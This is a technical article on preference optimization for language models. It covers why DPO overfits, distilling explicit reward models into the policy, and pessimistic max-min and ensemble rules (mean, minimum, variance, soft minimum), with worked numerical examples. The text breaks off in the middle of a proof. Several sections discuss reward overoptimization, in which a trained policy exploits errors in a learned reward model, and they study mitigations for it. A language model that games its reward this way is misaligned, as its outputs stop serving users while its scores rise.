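# Pessimistic and ensemble-based reward distillation for preference optimization

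## How DPO learns from comparisons and why it overfits

Pessimistic and ensemble-based reward distillation is a group of methods for fine-tuning language models on human preferences. The training data are comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer an annotator preferred. The older way of using such data, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with one supervised loss on the comparisons. Its method, DPO, needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the language model during training. DPO spread quickly, and the developers of Llama 3 and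 OLMo adopted it.

DPO also tends to overfit. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) traced this to the loss itself and proposed bringing back the reward model without the reinforcement learning. Their method first trains a reward model, then trains the language model, called the policy, to reproduce its scores. The pessimistic and ensemble variants also account for possible errors in those scores.

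### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. DPO, like most RLHF work, interprets such pairs through a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every response has a hidden reward $r$, and the chance that an annotator picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

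$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

That difference is the reward gap. With a gap of 0, annotators pick each response half the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the first response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. No finite gap makes the choice certain. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

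If the reward were known, the goal of training would be to earn a lot of it without drifting too far from the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

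The second term is the reverse KL divergence. It averages, over the responses that the trained policy gives, how much more probable that policy makes them than the reference did. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check it, substitute the formula back into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. That is largest exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

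If a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference, and their rewards are 1 and 0, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gives the first response a probability of 0.731. At $\beta = 0.5$, that probability rises to 0.881 because the penalty for moving away from the reference is smaller.

With real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

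$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, the reward that a policy behaves as if it had. In the two-response example at $\beta=1$ the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, and $\log Z$ is 0.62, so the sums return the original 1 and 0. The gap between the two responses is 1 with or without the $Z$ term, because that term is the same for both. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only gaps, the awkward constant drops out, and one can fit the policy to the comparisons directly:

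$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(g_\pi)\big], \qquad g_\pi = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the change of variables loses no generality, because under mild assumptions every reward function matches the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Each gradient step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-g_\pi)$, so pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the most weight.

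### Why a pair labelled once has no finite optimum

A numerical example shows the problem with the loss. In one case, a single annotator has seen a pair and marked the winner. In the other, four annotators have seen the same pair and three agreed on the winner.

| Implicit reward gap | Loss, one label | Average loss, three labels of four | Gradient weight, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.563 | 0.269 |
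| 3 | 0.049 | 0.799 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.500 | 0.00005 |

With four labels, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, where the Bradley-Terry probability equals the observed 75%. With one label, the observed frequency is 100%, which the Bradley-Terry probability approaches only as the gap goes to infinity, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts as the gap grows.

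In the original objective, $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference. This works in the formula for $\pi^*$ because the reward there is a fixed finite number. But $\beta$ cannot do this in the DPO loss, where the policy itself determines the reward and an infinite reward gap drives the probability of the rejected response to zero at any positive $\beta$. The choice of $\beta$ still visibly affects how far the policy drifts in a fixed number of training steps, because a smaller $\beta$ requires a larger log probability ratio for the same gap. A gap of 3 requires a ratio of 3 when $\beta = 1$ and 30 when $\beta = 0.1$.

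Fisch and colleagues state the result formally, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every global minimiser of the DPO loss then has an infinite probability ratio between winner and loser, relative to the reference, for every $\beta > 0$. Real networks use the same weights for every response, so widening the gap for one pair may narrow it for another. Fisch and colleagues argue that real policies can still come close to meeting the separate-parameter assumption, because they have billions of parameters and datasets usually contain only one or a few labels for each pair.

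### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it doesn't determine how large either probability should be. Fisch and colleagues show that, in their setting, a policy minimises the loss whenever it gives zero probability to every rejected response and any non-zero probability, however small, to every preferred one. The ratio is then infinite, but the policy may put the rest of its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data.

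For example, suppose the reference gives a probability of one third each to the winner, the loser and some unrelated text, and let $\beta = 1$. One policy gives the winner 0.99995 and the loser 0.00005. Another gives the winner 0.01, the loser 0.00000045 and the unrelated text 0.99. Under both policies, the winner is about 22,000 times as probable as the loser, so the gap is 10, the DPO loss is 0.00005, and the data give no basis for choosing between the policies.

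This shows that bad optima exist but leaves open whether training finds them. To find out, Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, a toy policy that has one parameter for each word and ignores word order. The probability of a text is proportional to $\exp(c \cdot \theta)$, where $c$ counts how often each word occurs. If $\theta$ starts at zero, every gradient step on a single pair adds a multiple of the same vector, the word counts of the winner minus those of the loser. Parameters for words that occur equally often in both texts don't change. The parameter for the word with the largest surplus in the winner increases most, so the text whose probability rises most is that one word repeated.

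Suppose the vocabulary is "very", "good" and "bad", the winner is "very very good" and the loser is "very very bad". Training raises the logit of "good", lowers that of "bad" and leaves that of "very" unchanged. With $\beta = 1$ and the untrained model as reference, the probabilities change as follows.

| Implicit reward gap | "very very good" | "very very bad" | "good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
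| 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 0.00004 | below 0.00001 | 0.980 |

The probability of the preferred answer rises slightly at first and then collapses, while the loss improves at every step. The early rise is compatible with the proof by Fisch and colleagues, which shows a steady fall in an upper bound on that probability. They also show that the collapse is faster when the preferred and rejected answers are similar. Stopping training early is therefore an awkward remedy, because stopping early enough to protect the similar pairs leaves the dissimilar ones underfitted.

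### Overoptimization in trained models

RLHF has a related and better-known problem called overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human annotators, trained a second reward model on its labels, and then optimised against the second model. Too much optimisation against this imperfect copy can lower the gold score.

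Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as distance from the reference policy increased. Runs that $\beta$ allowed to drift far did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

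Rafailov and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiment with two other losses on the same implicit reward gap, neither of which has an infinite optimum. IPO uses $(g_\pi-1)^2$, which has its minimum at a gap of 1, and SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-g_\pi)$, which is zero once the gap reaches 1. IPO held up better than DPO, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters, but SLiC behaved much like DPO, so the unbounded gap cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the rest may be that at $\beta = 0.05$ even a gap of 1 requires a log probability ratio of 20. Another part is that losses on pairs don't constrain how much probability goes to responses outside the pairs, as the three-response example showed. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the under-constrained nature of the problem.

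Developers usually fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before DPO begins, so those responses look like samples from the reference. Any policy that moves away from the reference will then, on average, lower their probability. That study found that win rates first rose and then fell as this probability declined, so the decline does not by itself show that training has failed. It also found that smaller models' implicit rewards followed response length much more closely than larger models' did, which suggests that a model with little capacity relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred from rejected responses. The bag-of-words model is an extreme case of this.

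### Distilling one reward model

If the label "this one won" forces the gap to infinity, one answer is to replace the label with a number. Suppose that a reward function $r$ is available. Fisch and colleagues train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the explicit ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim\rho}\left[\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\Big)^2\right].$$

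Here $\rho$ is whatever distribution the response pairs come from. The method is called distilled DPO, or d-DPO. For a pair whose explicit gap is 1, the loss is 0 at an implicit gap of 1, 4 at a gap of 3 and 81 at a gap of 10, so overshooting is now penalized. $\beta$ also matters again, because the best log probability ratio is the explicit gap divided by $\beta$, which is finite and shrinks as $\beta$ grows.

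Matching rewards one response at a time would require computing $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is intractable. Matching the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt avoids this because, as in DPO, the term appears in both rewards and cancels.

Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy that minimises this loss also maximises the original objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL. The formula for $\pi^*$ makes the squared difference zero on every pair, so zero is the minimum. Any other minimiser must also reach zero on every pair in the data, so it must have the same probability ratio as $\pi^*$ for every two responses. Since probabilities sum to one, only $\pi^*$ has those ratios. The theorem holds for any reward function that is finite everywhere, whether or not it comes from the Bradley-Terry model, provided that the pairs in $\rho$ cover all possible responses to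 every prompt and the reference gives each response some probability.

The second condition is strong. In the three-response example, if the target gap between winner and loser is 1 and no pair contains the unrelated text, a policy that gives the winner 0.01, the loser 0.0037 and the unrelated text 0.986 has a distillation loss of zero, up to rounding. The finite target removes the infinite gap but doesn't determine the pair's total probability. Fisch and colleagues show that for a single pair the distilled optimum gives the loser a sensible non-zero probability, but they hold the winner's probability fixed, so their result does not address this case. In practice, because the loss needs no labels, developers can widen the coverage by running the reward model once over as many response pairs as they like, including new samples from the reference policy.

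That is most of the extra computation. The developer computes the scores before policy training starts, and scoring a response is much faster than generating one. The reward model can also be far larger than the policy because nobody needs it after training, whereas in DPO one network has to serve as both.

### Whether an explicit reward model is a better teacher

In practice the true reward is unknown, and the natural substitute is a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that DPO would use. The reward model and the DPO policy learn from the same information and can minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss, so any advantage of training a reward model first has to come from how the two generalise.

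*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit reward models, which compute a score by applying one linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response, with implicit ones, which use the log probability ratio. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds with the same data, loss and starting model. They repeated this for six starting models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each reward model ranked an unseen pair correctly.

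| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Held-out pairs | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| | Another maths benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Razin and colleagues support the explanation that implicit reward models depend too much on particular words. They analyse how one gradient step on a pair changes the reward of another response. In an explicit model, the effect depends on how similar the responses' internal representations are, and these tend to encode meaning. In an implicit model, it also depends on whether the same tokens (word fragments) occur, so a response can lose reward when another with the same meaning but different words gains it. In a small test,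 they trained models on a handful of handwritten responses to favour agreement over disagreement with a statement, then paraphrased the responses. Explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so training had taught the implicit models the reverse of the intended preference on the unseen wordings.

They also tested the rival explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. On a graph puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, the implicit model identified correct solutions 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, even though it could not produce any.

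For the models trained on chat, the maths-and-code row shows a ten-point gap in the opposite direction. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work. The first row probably matters most for distillation, because Fisch and colleagues suggest scoring the same pairs used to train the reward model. A developer who distils on prompts from a new domain has less reason to trust the explicit model.

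Ranking accuracy is an imperfect measure in any case, because it ignores the size of each reward gap, which the distillation loss copies. The 2024 scaling-law study also found almost no relation between the accuracy of a DPO model's implicit reward and the quality of its text once model size was held constant. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) measured something closer to what distillation needs. They labelled dialogue data with a known reward model, so the true preference probabilities were available, and trained both kinds of model from the same Pythia checkpoints. The explicit model's probabilities were closer to the true ones, and it was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 candidate responses.

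Zhang and colleagues also flipped labels at random. The implicit model memorised the meaningless labels completely, while the explicit model stayed at chance. They attribute this to the implicit model's greater flexibility, since its output layer has one weight vector per vocabulary token and the explicit model has only one vector. They support this explanation with a bound on a fitted preference model's error, which grows with the logarithm of the number of functions the model could represent and shrinks with the number of pairs. The bound assumes a finite set of candidate functions, so for a neural network it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. They also caution that the comparison may not hold between models of different sizes.

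Results from *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, fit the pattern more loosely. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tulu 3 model averaged 55.4, while Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, averaged 68.0. The two models also had different training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the form of the reward alone.

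This evidence suggests that the explicit model is usually better for the policy to learn from on data like its training data, but it still makes mistakes. Even on held-out chat pairs, the explicit models in the Razin experiments misranked one pair in four, and distillation passes such mistakes on to the policy. Suppose that two responses are equally likely under the reference, that the true reward gap (first minus second) is −1, and that a reward model biased toward long answers puts it at +2. At $\beta = 1$ the policy should prefer the first response over the second with probability 0.27. Distillation instead drives this probability to 0.88, with a loss of zero. The theorem guarantees the best policy for the reward it is given, so a developer with one reward model cannot tell from the loss that the reward is wrong.

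## What "worst case over a family of rewards" means

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward models can do equally well on held-out comparisons and still disagree sharply about the responses that a policy produces after training. A developer who trains several reward models can therefore use their disagreement to identify responses with unreliable scores. Pessimistic methods put the plausible reward functions into a family $S$ and look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable member.

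### The max-min objective

Fisch and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The difference between the first two terms is the policy's gain, which is how much more reward its responses earn on average than a baseline policy's. Fisch and colleagues use the reference policy as the baseline, but any fixed policy would work. For each candidate policy, the minimum picks the reward in $S$ that makes the gain smallest. The maximum then picks the policy whose smallest gain, after the KL penalty, is largest. If $S$ contains only the true reward, the baseline term is a constant, so the problem reduces to the standard RLHF objective.

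Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and $S$ has two members.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The baseline always answers C. This example leaves out the KL penalty for now, because it would be infinite for any policy that departs from a reference that always answers C. A policy that always answers A gains 3 under model 1 and nothing under model 2, so its worst case is 0. Always answering B also has a worst case of 0. A policy that splits evenly between A and B gains 1.5 under either model. No policy has a better worst case, because the two gains add up to at most 3.

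The best policy here hedges by choosing randomly between responses. Pessimistic policies are often random, as Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare noted in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), because spreading probability protects against being wrong about any one option. Hedging protects only the average reward. If model 1 is right, half of the users still get a response worth 0. The minimum is also taken after averaging over prompts, so a policy can do badly on some prompts under the least favourable model if it does well enough on others.

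The KL penalty weakens the hedge but does not remove it. If the reference gives each response a probability of one third and $\beta = 1$, the max-min policy gives A and B 0.45 each and C 0.10. Training on the plain average of the two models would produce the same policy. For any finite family, the max-min policy is the best policy for some weighted average of the members, with the weights that make the best achievable result as low as possible. Those weights are equal in this example by symmetry, but they can also be unequal. Suppose that model 1 scores A at 10, model 2 scores it at −2, and both score B at 1 and C at 0. The plain average scores A at 4 and B at 1, so it favours A. Without the KL penalty, the max-min policy always answers B, because all of the weight falls on model 2.

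### Rules that combine the scores response by response

Most work on reward ensembles combines the models' scores for each response into one number and then trains on that number as if it came from a single model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three such rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. A fourth rule, the soft minimum, is

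$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i(x,y)/\beta}\Big),$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the models' scores. It lies between the minimum and the mean. The mean isn't pessimistic at all, as Coste and colleagues point out, because one model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average enough for the policy to exploit it.

In the example, response A has scores of 3 and 0, so its mean is 1.5 and its minimum is 0. The variance is 2.25, so the mean minus half the variance is $1.5 - 1.125 = 0.375$. The soft minimum at $\beta = 1$ is $-\log\big((e^{-3}+1)/2\big) \approx 0.64$. Response B has the same scores in the other order, so it gets the same values. Response C gets 0 under every rule.

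The response-level minimum thus scores all three responses at 0, so training on it gives no incentive to move the policy away from C. The max-min objective yields a gain of 1.5 on the same data. The response-level minimum combines model 2's score for A with model 1's score for B, which amounts to judging the policy by a reward function that matches neither model. In the max-min objective, the adversary must choose one model and use it for every response, so it cannot use the low scores for both A and B against a policy that mixes them.

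For any policy, the average of the response-level minimum is at most the smallest of the averages under the individual models. The response-level rule is therefore more cautious than the max-min objective, and it suits a developer who wants each response to be acceptable under every model. Its combined score also doesn't depend on the policy, so a developer can compute it once and use it in place of $r$ in the distillation loss. In the max-min objective, the least favourable model can change whenever the policy changes.

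### Offsets, baselines and scale

Comparisons don't determine the constant for each prompt, so two models trained on the same pairs may differ by any amount in their overall level. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this makes the minimum and the median of an ensemble "meaningless" unless the developer corrects for it. For example, adding 10 to every score of model 2 leaves its preferences unchanged but can change the ensemble's minimum and median.

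| Rule | A, B, C before | A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 6.5, 6.5, 5 |
| Minimum | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.375, 0.375, 0 | 0.375, −14.625, −7.5 |
| Soft minimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.64, 0.64, 0 | 3.69, 0.69, 0.69 |

Only the mean keeps the same gaps between responses. The minimum now reproduces model 1's rewards and ignores model 2's, and the soft minimum does nearly the same. The variance rule ranks B below C, although neither model does.

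The max-min objective gives the same answer as before, because the extra 10 appears in both the policy's reward and the baseline's and cancels. Without the baseline term, the offset would change that answer too. Model 2 would give every policy at least 10, so model 1 would always be the least favourable, and the best policy would always answer A, which gains nothing if model 2 is right. For the response-level rules, a developer can subtract the baseline's average reward under each model before combining the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a small term to reward model training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

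Subtracting the baseline matters even when the models' reward levels are meaningful. Suppose the baseline always answers C, model 1 scores A at 1 and C at 0, and model 2 scores A at 2 and C at 5. Maximizing the worst-case reward selects A, because A's lowest score is 1 and C's is 0. If model 2 is right, A's reward is 3 lower than the baseline's. Maximizing the worst-case gain over the baseline selects C.

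Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call these two choices absolute and relative pessimism. Relative pessimism sets a lower bound on the best policy's score, as the objective of Fisch and colleagues shows. The reference policy has zero gain and zero KL divergence whichever model applies, so the best policy must score at least 0. If $S$ contains the true reward, the true gain of that policy is at least $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference, so it is never worse than the reference.

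Cheng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sequential decisions, where the floor holds for any setting of the parameter that controls the degree of pessimism. With absolute pessimism, only well-chosen settings give an improvement. In one of their simulated control tasks, their method beat the policy that had collected the data at settings from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. The argument for the floor carries over directly to language tasks, though they did not test any.

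The baseline can also change during training. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that solves a similar max-min problem in rounds, with new preference data each round and the previous round's policy as the baseline. Each new policy then has to improve on the previous one under the least favourable reward model that fits the data so far.

Subtraction doesn't remove differences in scale. If model 2's scores were ten times as large, the gains would balance at a probability of 0.91 for A and 0.09 for B, so the model with the smaller scores would largely determine the outcome. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale in principle, but a reward model that has overfitted its pairs has inflated score gaps, so it has less influence on the worst case than a better calibrated one.

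### Where the mean, minimum and variance rules come from

Coste and colleagues present their rules as heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from the soft minimum. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution $p$, which for an ensemble puts probability $1/k$ on each model's score. An adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two:

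$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary's best choice is $Q \propto p\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which moves probability towards low scores. For response A at $\beta = 1$, it raises the weight on model 2, which scores the response 0, from 0.5 to 0.95. The expected reward falls to 0.14 and the penalty for moving away from $p$ is 0.50, which add up to the 0.64 found above.

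The mean and the minimum are the two extremes of this formula. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary cannot afford to move away from $p$, and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, moving costs nothing, all of the weight goes to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. The variance rule comes from expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

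where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores and $\kappa_3$ measures their skew. If the scores follow a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero, and the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ is exact. For response A, whose two scores look nothing like a normal distribution, the approximation is good only when $\beta$ is large.

| $\beta$ | Soft minimum | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
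|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −9.75 |

The derivation shows what each rule assumes. Using the mean assumes that disagreement between the models doesn't matter. Using the minimum assumes that the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, and discards all but the lowest score. If nine models out of ten score a response at 3 and one scores it at 0, the minimum is 0, while the soft minimum at $\beta = 1$ is 1.93. The variance rule assumes roughly normal scores, and tuning $\lambda$ freely also assumes that the degree of pessimism is unrelated to $\beta$.

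Hahami and colleagues offer $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ as a principled default, but that value depends on a simplifying assumption. They set the $\beta$ that limits the adversary equal to the $\beta$ that limits the policy, although the two are separate quantities.

Their advice for small ensembles is also open to question. They recommend the variance rule because higher-order terms are hard to estimate from a few models, but even the variance has a relative error of about 71% with five models. They divide by $k-1$ in the variance, where Coste and colleagues divide by $k$. With two models this doubles the variance, and A scores −0.75. That is below C's score and both models' scores for A, so a policy would learn to avoid a response that no model rates worse than the baseline. The soft minimum needs no variance estimate and never falls below the lowest score. However, it tends to come out too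 high with few models, and one very low score dominates it at small $\beta$, as Hahami and colleagues also describe.

Because the adversary changes the reward of each response separately, the derivation covers only response-level rules. It does not cover the max-min objective, in which one model has to apply to all responses.

Experiments have given conflicting results about the minimum. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on labels from a larger "gold" model, with a quarter of the labels flipped, and used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 sampled responses. The gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance rule. Eisenstein and colleagues, who worked largely with human preference labels, found that the minimum did worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues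 suggest that the minimum does badly when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike. That doesn't explain why the two studies differ, since both used five members and those in the Coste study differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The difference in labels may matter more.

### Why pessimism, and what it costs

Pessimism doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian treatment of the same uncertain reward gives the formula with the signs reversed, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which scores A at 2.36, well above its mean. The argument for lowering uncertain rewards depends on what happens when a policy searches for high scores. It was first worked out in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try anything new.

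Buckman and colleagues illustrate pessimism with a choice between 1,000 actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and was tried 10,000 times. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and was tried once. Choosing the action with the highest observed average almost never selects the first action, because at least one of the other 999 has almost certainly succeeded in its only trial and so has a perfect average of 1. A pessimistic strategy instead chooses the action with the highest lower confidence bound. At 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's bound is about 0.97 for the first action and below zero for an action with one success in one trial, so the pessimistic strategy chooses the first action.

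They turn this into a general inequality. Let $f$ be the true value of each option, $\hat f$ its estimated value, $x^*$ the truly best option and $\hat x$ the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \le \min_x\big\{[f(x^*)-f(x)] + [f(x)-\hat f(x)]\big\} + \max_x\big\{\hat f(x)-f(x)\big\}.$$

The first term is small if there is a good option that the estimate doesn't underrate by much. The last is small only if the estimate overrates no option by much. So one large overestimate can ruin the choice, while underestimates do harm only if they affect every good option. The labelled data cover very few of the responses a language model can choose from, so some overestimates are nearly certain. In the Coste experiments with reinforcement learning, the policy found them. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5 times over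 training when the policy maximised their mean, and by about 20% under the variance rule.

Lowering the estimates also underrates good options, and the first term of the inequality reflects this drawback of pessimism. Suppose the well-tested action succeeded only 60% of the time and one of the others always succeeded. The lower bounds would still favour the tested action, and the pessimist would lose an average of 0.4 per choice. In the guarantee of Buckman and colleagues, the uncertainty penalty has a weight from 0 to 1. The guarantee multiplies the uncertainty of good options by 1 plus that weight and the worst overestimate by 1 minus it, so the best weight usually lies between the extremes. The penalty has to be larger where less is known, because lowering every estimate by the same amount would leave the ranking of the options unchanged.

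*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) obtains a penalty of this kind by flipping the sign of the bonus that agents that can explore often add to the value of actions they have rarely tried.

The KL penalty in RLHF is a crude form of pessimism. Buckman and colleagues call methods that penalise any departure from the data-collecting policy "proximal", and show that this penalty amounts to assuming the same maximal uncertainty everywhere. The penalty does not shrink as data accumulates, so a proximal method may never reach the best policy. In Freeway, one of the four small video games they tested, their proximal agent barely improved on imitation, while an agent with no pessimism came close to the optimum on some datasets.

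A similar loss in performance occurs with language models. Coste and colleagues needed a KL weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimization with a single reward model, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. With an ensemble using the minimum or variance rule, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with little or no loss in gold score. An ensemble can let the policy change freely where its members agree, which a KL penalty cannot do.

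### How large the family should be

This approach depends on which rewards $S$ contains. Fisch and colleagues note that if $S$ is too small, it may include no good approximation to the true reward, and if it is too large, the policy has to stay almost identical to the reference, because at least one reward in $S$ will penalise any given change.

The example with A, B and C shows both failures. If $S$ contains only model 1, the best policy always answers A, and it gains nothing if model 2 is right. If we keep both models and add a third that scores A and B at 1 and C at 0, the even split still wins, but its worst-case gain drops from 1.5 to 1. If the third model scores A and B at −1 instead, every policy that ever leaves C has a negative worst case, and the best policy is the baseline. This one model rules out a policy that gains under the other two, and it would do so even in a family of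 a hundred. Adding a member can never raise the worst-case gain. With the mean or the soft minimum, by contrast, one model's share of the average shrinks as the ensemble grows.

The true reward is unlikely to be in $S$ exactly, so the guarantee depends on how close the nearest member is. If some member is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every response, the policy's average reward under the two differs by at most $\varepsilon$, and so does the baseline's. The true gain is then at least the worst-case gain minus $2\varepsilon$. For the even split with two models, a member within 0.5 of the true reward guarantees a gain of at least 0.5, while a member within 0.75 guarantees no positive gain. Enlarging the family can reduce $\varepsilon$, but it can also reduce the worst-case gain. Fisch and colleagues therefore aim for the smallest family that contains a reasonable approximation to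 the true reward.

Adding rewards to $S$ helps only if they err in different ways. Developers often build $S$ by training several reward models on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which every model in an ensemble assigns a positive score to a wordy reply that fails to answer the user. The worst case over $S$ is then wrong too, and no rule for combining the scores can correct it.

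## Turning the worst case into a training loss

The max-min objective is awkward to optimise directly. A policy's gain is an average over its own responses, so every update would need fresh samples, and the least favourable reward can change after each update. Fisch and colleagues therefore convert the objective into a supervised loss on fixed response pairs. They justify this with a theorem they call pessimistic distillation, whose proof swaps the maximum and the minimum. The swap is valid for some families of rewards but not, in general, for a finite list of reward models.

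### From the max-min problem to a rule for choosing a policy

For a single prompt, write the quantity inside the max-min as

$$G(\pi,r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With many prompts, $G$ is an average over them and the argument is the same. One can picture two players, a policy player who wants $G$ to be large and an adversary who wants it to be small. In the max-min problem, the adversary picks a reward after seeing the policy. The proof begins by reversing the order, so that the adversary commits to a reward and the policy player responds:

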